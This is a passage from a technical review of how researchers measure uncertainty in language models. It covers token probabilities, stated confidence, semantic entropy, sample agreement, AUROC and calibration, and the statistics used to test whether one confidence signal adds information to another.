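# Separating answer-quality judgment from fluency signals in language model uncertainty

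## What the question is and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not the content is true. A fluent answer that is factually wrong is called a hallucination, and readers usually can't detect it from the wording. Researchers therefore look for another quantity that tends to be high when an answer is right and low when it is wrong. Candidates include the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes, the agreement among its repeated answers to one question, the confidence figure it gives when asked, and its internal computations, which researchers can read if they have access. The first two mostly measure how readily the model produces an answer, so they are fluency signals. Researchers dispute whether the other two add an answer-quality judgment, meaning an evaluation of whether the finished answer fits its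 question.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) collects wrong answers to questions that the same models could also answer correctly. One came from Mistral-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Asked plainly who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the model answered Scholastic Inc. When the question came after a few chatty sentences in the voice of a child with a big school project, the model instead named the book's author, J.K. Rowling. It gave the first word, or part of a word, of that answer a probability of 0.99.

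Suppose someone shows the model this question and answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. A reply that only restates the 0.99 in another form adds no information. But if the model has some way to check whether a novelist's name fits a question about publishers, it could give a much lower probability and expose the error.

### Token probabilities, layers and activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A token probability is the probability the model gave to a token at that step. For an answer of several tokens, these probabilities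 have to be combined, usually by adding or averaging their logarithms.

A language model converts input text into probabilities through a stack of layers. At every token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The update combines arithmetic on the position's own numbers with attention, which brings in information from other positions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of two models that recur in this research. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per position, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

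Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations that produce the first token of an answer cannot depend on the rest of it. Activations at the end of the answer, or at the token right after it, can draw on the whole question and the whole answer. These activations consist of thousands of numbers, which could represent a judgment of the finished answer that never affected the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether models form such a judgment.

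### Ways of asking for confidence

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. (Papers call it verbal or verbalized confidence, even when it is a number.) One prompt in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a question with its earlier answer and requests an integer from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (almost certain). The paper's main prompt instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase covers a tenth of the probability scale, and the researchers convert it to the midpoint of its range, so "Likely", which covers 0.6 to 0.7, counts as 0.65.

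Other papers convert phrases to numbers differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven steps from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) takes its values from a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase conveyed to them. It also tries a second conversion, which gives each phrase the share of answers that were correct when the model used it on a separate set of questions. Because this second conversion is fitted to the model's own accuracy, it accounts for part of any good match between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

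Researchers also choose how to word the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, and the terms "probability", "certainty" and "confidence". Some prompts request the answer and the confidence together, while others request them in two rounds.

A third format has the model judge a proposed answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, for instance that George Washington was the first president of the United States, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They record the probability the model gives to the "True" option, which they call P(True). This is also a token probability, but for a different token, so it can differ from the probability of the answer itself. In the Harry Potter case, the 0.99 is the probability that the model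 writes Rowling's name, while P(True) would be the probability that it chooses "True" when shown her name as the proposed answer.

Kadavath and colleagues caution that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. This applies to every format in which the model sees its own answer again. Asking "How confident are you in your answer?" may therefore work much like asking about someone else's answer, unless the layout of the conversation shows who wrote it.

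P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Stated confidence, given as a number or a phrase, requires only a chat window. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence is the only measure an outsider can get for many widely used models, so it matters what it represents.

### AUROC and calibration

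A confidence signal has two different uses. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, and it can accurately estimate the probability that an answer is right.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

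Only the order matters. Divide all five confidences by ten and the AUROC is still 0.83, although a model that gives its correct answers a 6 to 9% chance of being correct is plainly miscalibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of all the answers that get 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, usually ten of them. In each bin they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

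$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.95 and seven of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25. It gives ten more a confidence of 0.55, and five are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Here each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

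A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and badly on the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so its confidence scores can't be used to find the 25 errors. The second gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. Its AUROC is 1, but all 100 answers fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.985 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its ECE is 0.235. Given some questions with known answers, it is easy to correct the second model's scores by mapping them to new values, but no such mapping would help find the first model's errors, because its right and wrong answers all have the same score. AUROC is therefore the more useful measure for detecting hallucinations.

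ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the same model could get different scores under different methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use bins of equal width and count the confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions and, for multiple choice, count only the most likely option.

Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct responses from one's errors, from bias, a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. For example, someone who gives every answer the same high rating has a strong bias but shows no sensitivity.

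### First-order and second-order confidence

People often realise they have made a mistake before anyone tells them. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review the evidence on this ability and on confidence ratings in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, and conclude that both rely on processing that continues after the decision. Fleming and Daw set out mathematically what such a system requires, and language model researchers have borrowed their terms.

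Their basic task has two possible answers. Dots on a screen move left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$), and a person has to say which. The person's internal evidence $X$ is a noisy sample centred on the true value of $d$, and the response is "right" whenever $X$ is above zero. In a first-order account, the signal that chose the answer also sets the confidence. If both directions are equally common and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives

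$$P(\text{right} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X/\sigma^2}}$$

This is above one half exactly when $X$ is positive, which is exactly when the person answers "right". The same holds for "left" when $X$ is negative, so confidence in the chosen answer never falls below 0.5. If the dots move left, the noise has variance 1 and the sample is +0.05, the person wrongly answers "right" with a confidence of about 0.52. The evidence still favours that answer, though only slightly, so the person has no grounds for thinking the other one better.

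In a second-order account, a separate evaluation sets the confidence, using a second sample of evidence that is related but not identical to the first. Suppose the second sample in the same trial is −1.5, with the same amount of noise but independent of the first. On its own, it leaves a 5% chance that the dots moved right. The evaluation also considers the response, since someone who answered "right" probably had some evidence for it. With this much noise, people answer "right" in 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones. Combining the second sample with the response gives a confidence of about 0.21. The person has detected their own error, in the sense that they answered "right" but now think "left" is more likely. Fleming and Daw compare this computation to judging somebody else's performance.

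How well the second-order model detects errors depends on how far the two samples differ. As their correlation approaches 1, with equal noise in both, it reduces to the first-order model and error detection disappears. In an intermediate version, new evidence arrives after the response and adds to the old. Confidence can also fall below one half in this version, which Fleming and Daw treat as a special case of the second-order model. In every version, detecting errors requires information that the original choice did not use.

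For a language model, token probabilities serve as the first signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe a first-order account, in which stated confidence is a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer. On a second-order account, it reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues compare the difference to that between recall and recognition. A person may fail to retrieve a name and still recognise that the one that came to mind is wrong.

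The floor of 0.5 does not apply to an open question, because it has more than two possible answers. A model's top choice can have a probability of only 0.3. Low token probabilities can therefore mark an answer as doubtful even on a first-order account. Under greedy decoding, however, each token is the one the model ranked highest at that step, so the signal that selected it cannot also identify a better one. Sampling is different because it may select a token that the model ranked low. The 0.99 for Rowling is the hard case because the first signal shows no doubt, and only a second signal could indicate that the answer might be wrong.

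### Two questions, often run together

The contrast between the two accounts bears on whether stated confidence contains information that token probabilities lack. Evidence that it does is easily mistaken for evidence that the extra information tracks correctness, which is a separate question.

When token probabilities don't fully explain a model's reported confidence, the unexplained part need not be a judgment of answer quality. The model could be adding a random number to its token probability, which would be worthless, or reporting higher confidence whenever an answer is long or contains a famous name. Kumaran raises a less obvious possibility, that the extra part is readiness to commit, a disposition to stand behind the answer when given the chance to withdraw it. A person can be ready to defend an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right, and the same might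 be true of a model. Even a real second evaluation of the answer may be a poor one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues note that people tend to inflate their confidence in an option once they have chosen it.

Suppose the model, when asked, had put its confidence in the Harry Potter answer at 40%. That is far below the token probability of 0.99, but one low figure on one wrong answer would be little evidence that the model could detect its mistakes. We would also need its stated confidence for correct answers that it wrote with a probability of 0.99. If that is 90%, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones where the token probability cannot. If it is also 40%, stated confidence does not help find errors, even though it differs from the token probability.

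The two questions also require different data. A researcher can test whether stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities using only the model's outputs, without knowing which answers were correct. To answer the second question, the researcher needs an answer key.

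## Sequence likelihood, entropy and agreement between samples

Researchers must combine an answer's token probabilities into one number before they can compare them with the model's stated confidence. Different methods of doing this can rank the same two answers in opposite order. Some scores depend on the exact wording of a single answer, while others depend on how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times.

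### Scores from one answer

Suppose a model writes an answer of three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Each probability takes the earlier tokens as given, so the chance of sampling exactly these tokens is the product, 0.36. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, this sequence likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Long products soon become too small for computer arithmetic, so researchers usually add the logarithms instead. Here the sum is −1.02, and the ranking of answers stays the same.

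Papers often call this score the maximum sequence probability when the answer comes from greedy decoding, but greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose two possible first tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but the best answer starting with the second token has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

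Sequence likelihood falls with length, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Five tokens at 0.9 give 0.59 and twenty give 0.12, even if the longer answer is just as likely to be true. Length normalization divides the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

For the three tokens above, the mean log-probability is −0.34. Raising $e$ to that power gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, about 0.71. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, here 1.41, so a high perplexity means low confidence. All three are the same quantity on different scales, so they rank answers identically and have the same AUROC.

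Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. They consider this roughly true only in some cases. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with very short reference answers, a long reply may well be a sign of uncertainty.

Averaging can also hide a single doubtful token. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, a year of birth, has 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.93, although the only fact that matters is in doubt. Some researchers therefore use the lowest token probability in the answer. The table compares this sentence with the three-token answer.

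| Score | Three tokens (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) | Twenty tokens (nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.3) | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.36 | 0.25 | Three tokens |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.93 | Twenty tokens |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.07 | Twenty tokens |
| Lowest token probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | Three tokens |

The lowest token probability measures uncertainty about an answer well if the least likely token is the one that states the fact. But a token can also have a low probability because the sentence could have opened in several ways, and a longer answer has more chances to contain such a token.

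Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model could have written instead. At position $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<i}, x)\,\ln p(v \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If fifty alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 2.65 nats. Researchers then average the entropies over the answer or take the highest. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, found in preliminary tests that the highest value worked noticeably better than the average. Entropy still can't show whether the alternatives are fifty different facts or fifty ways to phrase one.

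### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the wording

Sequence likelihood is the probability of one string of text, but most facts can be written as many different strings. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The likelihood of "Paris" alone suggests that the model is only 50% confident, but the two answers that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9.

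Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to 1, so different wordings of a correct answer compete for probability. In one multiple-choice example, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

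Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase is then scored by how much the question raises its probability. With the correction, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. However, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions.

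*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change a model's choice when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and strings outside the list have another 0.2. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would only reach 0.4. Likelihood can still be a wrong measure of confidence when the condition holds. If the outside 0.2 belongs to synonyms of the leading option, the model's probability for that answer is 0.7, not 0.5.

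Another remedy gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. Suppose the four words of "The capital is Paris" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97. Most of the uncertainty is about the first word. The unweighted geometric mean is 0.76, but it rises to 0.88 if "Paris" gets a weight of 0.7 and the other words get 0.1 each. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) cites several methods of this kind, including those of Duan and colleagues and Bakman and colleagues. Weighting does not help when the key word itself can be worded differently, as with "USA" and "United States".

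Fadeeva and colleagues deal with that case by looking at the alternatives to each word. When a model writes a biography, its probabilities reflect doubt about which claim to make next, doubt about how to phrase the claim, and doubt about the fact. Only doubt about the fact is useful for finding errors. Their claim-conditioned probability for a word $y_j$ is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(y_j) = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} p(v \mid y_{<j}, x)}{\sum_{v \in T} p(v \mid y_{<j}, x)}$$

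Here $M$ contains the words that would leave the meaning unchanged, including $y_j$ itself. $T$ contains those words plus any that would make the same type of claim with different content. Suppose that after "She studied" a model gives "painting" a probability of 0.35, "art" 0.15, "sculpture" 0.10 and "at" 0.40, and writes "painting". Fadeeva and colleagues treat "art" and "painting" as two wordings of one claim. "Sculpture" contradicts that claim, so it is only in $T$. "At" would begin a different type of claim, about where she studied, so it is in neither set. The result is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, compared with the plain probability of 0.35.

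A small language model sorts the altered texts by whether each one implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. The score for a whole claim is the product of its words' scores, with words such as "the" and "of" counted as 1. The researchers hand-labelled 100 claims from English biographies written by Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter open model. On these claims, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the plain product, 0.69 for the highest token entropy and 0.65 for perplexity. The sample was small, but the method also led on larger, automatically labelled sets, for example by 0.66 to 0.60 on Vicuna's biographies. The lead was smaller for GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.58 to 0.54, possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token.

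### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

Sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same is a more direct way to remove doubt about wording. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model makes this judgment, and it agreed with hand labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the likelihoods of its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

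$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In the Paris example, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging "Paris" with "It's Paris" brings it down to 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, add a discrete version that needs no token probabilities. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings, the discrete semantic entropy is

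$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Agreement between samples is the share that give the most common answer, here 0.6. Unlike entropy, it does not depend on how the other four samples are distributed. The entropy is 0.67 if those four all give the same rival answer and 1.23 if they give four different ones.

Semantic entropy describes the model's answers to a question as a whole, whereas agreement can score one particular answer. In the 6, 3, 1 case, the semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees. Agreement is 0.6 for the most common answer and 0.1 for the rarest. Agreement is therefore the closer comparison when researchers ask whether a model has judged a specific answer.

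Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on full-sentence answers in 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from length-normalized likelihoods without grouping answers by meaning. The discrete version did about as well as the full one. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, ten samples per TriviaQA question contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

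The results depend partly on how researchers sample answers and group them by meaning. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, has to be high enough to produce alternative answers but not so high that accuracy suffers. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that such details made fairly little difference. Grouping can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

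Long passages need an extra step because two samples of a biography may cover different parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues split the passage into claims, have a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

Neither measure can detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers G12D. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-3-8B. On some questions all the answers were wrong and varied, and on others all were wrong and nearly identical. In the second case, semantic entropy is close to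 zero and agreement is close to 1, just as they are when the model consistently answers correctly.

Mistral's answer to the Harry Potter question is probably of this kind. Mistral assigns a probability of 0.99 to the first token of Rowling's name, so ten samples would all begin with that token about 90% of the time.

### One answer or ten

Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one answer, and Aichberger and colleagues argued in 2024 that the extra computation often brings no benefit. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. Entropy follows from the logarithmic rule, which uses the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The zero-one rule depends only on whether the outcome given the highest probability occurred. Under that rule, a model's uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer,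 and the likelihood of a single greedy answer approximates that probability.

Across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this score's AUROC averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the measures that used ten samples. The score came first in 13 of 18 settings.

The greedy score's lead depended on the type of answer and how it was graded. For short answers graded by word overlap with a reference, the greedy score beat the best sampling measure in each setting by an average of 0.013. When a language model graded the short answers, the lead was only 0.005. For full sentences, the greedy score won on three models and lost on three. A short phrase leaves little room for alternative wordings, so it makes sense that grouping by meaning helps less there.

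Later comparisons have not produced a stable ranking. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods under seven ways of grading answers, and the ranking changed with the grading method. Sequence likelihood was among the methods whose rank changed most, partly because it and several grading methods share a bias against long answers. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage for grouping answers by meaning on three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Both versions of semantic entropy averaged between 0.75 and 0.77, while length-normalized entropy averaged between 0.62 and 0.66. On biomedical questions, length-normalized entropy scored 0.47 for one model, which is worse than chance.

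However, Wang and colleagues graded answers by word overlap and did not test the likelihood of a single greedy answer, so their results do not refute the 2024 finding. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), from the group behind that finding, still says the greedy score performs very well in practice. The score is a serious baseline for short factual answers, but the evidence for using it on full sentences is much weaker.

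### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token at every step. Companies that offer their models only through an online interface decide how many of these probabilities to reveal, and users have described the limits they met in posts on the companies' developer forums.

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* gives a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano. That is enough to compute sequence likelihood and claim-conditioned probability and to approximate token entropy. But according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not provided token probabilities for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, since its first, o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread active in March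 2026, quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series.

There are exceptions. In January 2026 a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return token probabilities if the developer switches reasoning off, but not if the developer also requires a fixed output format. On Google's forum, *Get logprobs at output token level* records a refused request for token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All these models have successors, and access can change with each release, so the posts are a guide only to past practice.

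Discrete semantic entropy and agreement between samples require only the text of the answers, so outsiders can use them even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. Outsiders can also use the model's stated confidence, which takes much less compute than sampling.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

Agreement between samples depends less on fluency than sequence likelihood does. Sequence likelihood measures how likely a model is to produce one particular wording, while agreement estimates how much probability the model gives to a meaning, however it is worded. That probability reflects knowledge, since a model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it in different phrasings. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

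Agreement between samples does not require the model to evaluate a finished answer. It comes from the same probabilities that generate the answers, so it remains a first-order signal in Fleming and Daw's terms. Those probabilities can thus contain knowledge that the likelihood of any single wording does not reveal.

Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example shows how this can mislead. In the first version, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, so their shared meaning has a probability of 0.9. In a second version, "Paris" still has a probability of 0.5, but the other answers are "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. Suppose the model states a confidence of 90% in the first version and 50% in the second. Stated confidence then seems to add a lot of information beyond sequence likelihood, because it separates two cases in which the likelihood of "Paris" is the same. But it adds no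 information beyond the probability of the meaning, which is also 0.9 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

A study that controls only for sequence likelihood may therefore conclude that stated confidence, or a signal read from the model's activations, reflects a judgment of the answer when it only excludes uncertainty about wording. Adding agreement between samples to the baseline makes the test stricter, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the share in ten samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Another signal could then appear to add information just because it measures the same underlying probability with less noise.

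## How to measure what one signal adds to another

Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between samples tend to rise and fall together because all three are usually higher on easy questions. Two signals can therefore both predict an outcome even if neither adds anything to the other. To test whether a new signal adds information, researchers predict the outcome from the existing signal alone, then from both together, and compare the results. Several common features of the data can make a useless signal look informative in this comparison or hide the value of a useful one.

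### Dividing the explained variance

The usual score for a prediction is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variation that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for answer $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

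Variance partitioning takes three regressions: one on the baseline alone, one on the new signal alone and one on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give $R^2$ values of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.48. The unique and shared parts are then

$$U_{\text{new}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

$$U_{\text{base}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{new}} = 0.48 - 0.45 = 0.03$$

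$$C = R^2_{\text{base}} + R^2_{\text{new}} - R^2_{\text{both}} = 0.10 + 0.45 - 0.48 = 0.07$$

The three parts add up to 0.48, leaving 0.52 of the variation unexplained. The unique part measures how much adding the signal to the baseline improves the prediction.

Statisticians use commonality analysis to measure what one signal adds to others. *Unveiling the Structure of Cognitive Vulnerability for Depression* (2016) applies it to three risk factors for depression, and the same method works for three confidence signals A, B and C. It takes seven regressions, one for each combination of signals. The part of the explained variance unique to A is $R^2_{ABC} - R^2_{BC}$, and the part shared by A and B but not C is $R^2_{AC} + R^2_{BC} - R^2_{C} - R^2_{ABC}$.

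The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, also divides the shared part. It averages what a signal adds over every order in which the signals could enter the regression. In the invented example, the new signal adds 0.45 if it enters first and 0.38 if it enters second, so its Shapley share is 0.415. The baseline's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.03, or 0.065. These shares divide the credit for the whole prediction, but they can't show whether the new signal adds anything to the baseline, because an exact copy of the baseline would add nothing and still get half the credit.

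### Yes-or-no outcomes

An answer is either right or wrong, so researchers usually predict correctness with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the signals into a probability. The likelihood $L$ of a fitted model is the product of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Researchers fit one model on the baseline and a second on the baseline plus the new signal. The models are nested, because the second contains everything in the first. The likelihood-ratio test uses

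$$G = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{both}} - \ln L_{\text{base}})$$

If the new signal adds nothing, $G$ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. McFadden's $R^2$ measures the size of the improvement instead:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

where the null model gives every answer the same probability, the overall share of correct answers. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, which makes $\ln L_{\text{null}}$ about −562. If the log-likelihood is −500 with the baseline and −490 with both signals, $G$ is 20, which would be extremely unlikely for a useless signal. But McFadden's $R^2$ only rises from 0.11 to 0.13. The test answers whether the signal adds anything at all, and here the answer is "yes, but very little".

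Kumaran splits McFadden's $R^2$ among three confidence signals by fitting all seven combinations of them. He does this separately for two outcomes, whether the answer was correct and whether the model later withdrew it. He warns against comparing the total $R^2$ for the two outcomes, because McFadden's $R^2$ depends on the null model, which depends on how common the outcome is. Models in the study withdrew between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the question set. Kumaran therefore compares the two outcomes using AUROC, which does not depend on how common the outcome is.

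The change in AUROC measures how much better the new signal makes the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, but it is a poor basis for a significance test. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated studies of 500 patients in which a new medical marker was added to an existing one. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended, while the standard test of the change in AUROC did so at most 0.6% of the time. A test this conservative often misses real effects. In one setting with a weak but real new marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in 60% of the simulated studies, while the AUROC test detected it in 10%.

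The AUROC test failed partly because Vickers and colleagues, copying common practice, fitted the models and compared them on the same patients. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (2013) explains that the test assumes both models were fixed beforehand and are compared on independent data. A reasonable procedure is to test whether the signal adds anything with a likelihood-ratio test, then report the change in AUROC on answers not used for fitting. Kumaran does the second step with cross-validation and a paired bootstrap, which resamples the answers 1,000 times with replacement and recomputes both AUROCs on each sample. The spread of the differences between them gives a confidence interval.

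### Residuals and reversed regressions

Residualization removes the baseline from the signal before testing it. Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and keeps what is left over:

$$\varepsilon = \text{stated confidence} - (a + b \times \text{token probability})$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.4. For an answer with a token probability of 0.9, the line predicts a stated confidence of 0.86. If the stated confidence is actually 0.70, the residual is −0.16, so the model is less confident than expected from its token probability.

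For a linear regression, the squared correlation between this residual and the outcome equals the new signal's unique $R^2$, so the two methods agree. Residuals are handy because researchers can test the same leftover against several outcomes, and also because they have a sign. Kumaran measures how much of the signal's predictive power survives with

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{residual}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - 0.5} \times 100\%$$

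If the raw signal has an AUROC of 0.70 and its residual has 0.64, the residual retains 70% of the signal's AUROC above chance (0.14 of 0.20). The regression line is an estimate, so Kumaran refits it in every bootstrap sample.

Partial eta squared turns the regression around. The confidence signal becomes the outcome, and researchers ask which facts about an answer account for its variation. For each factor, such as whether the answer was correct,

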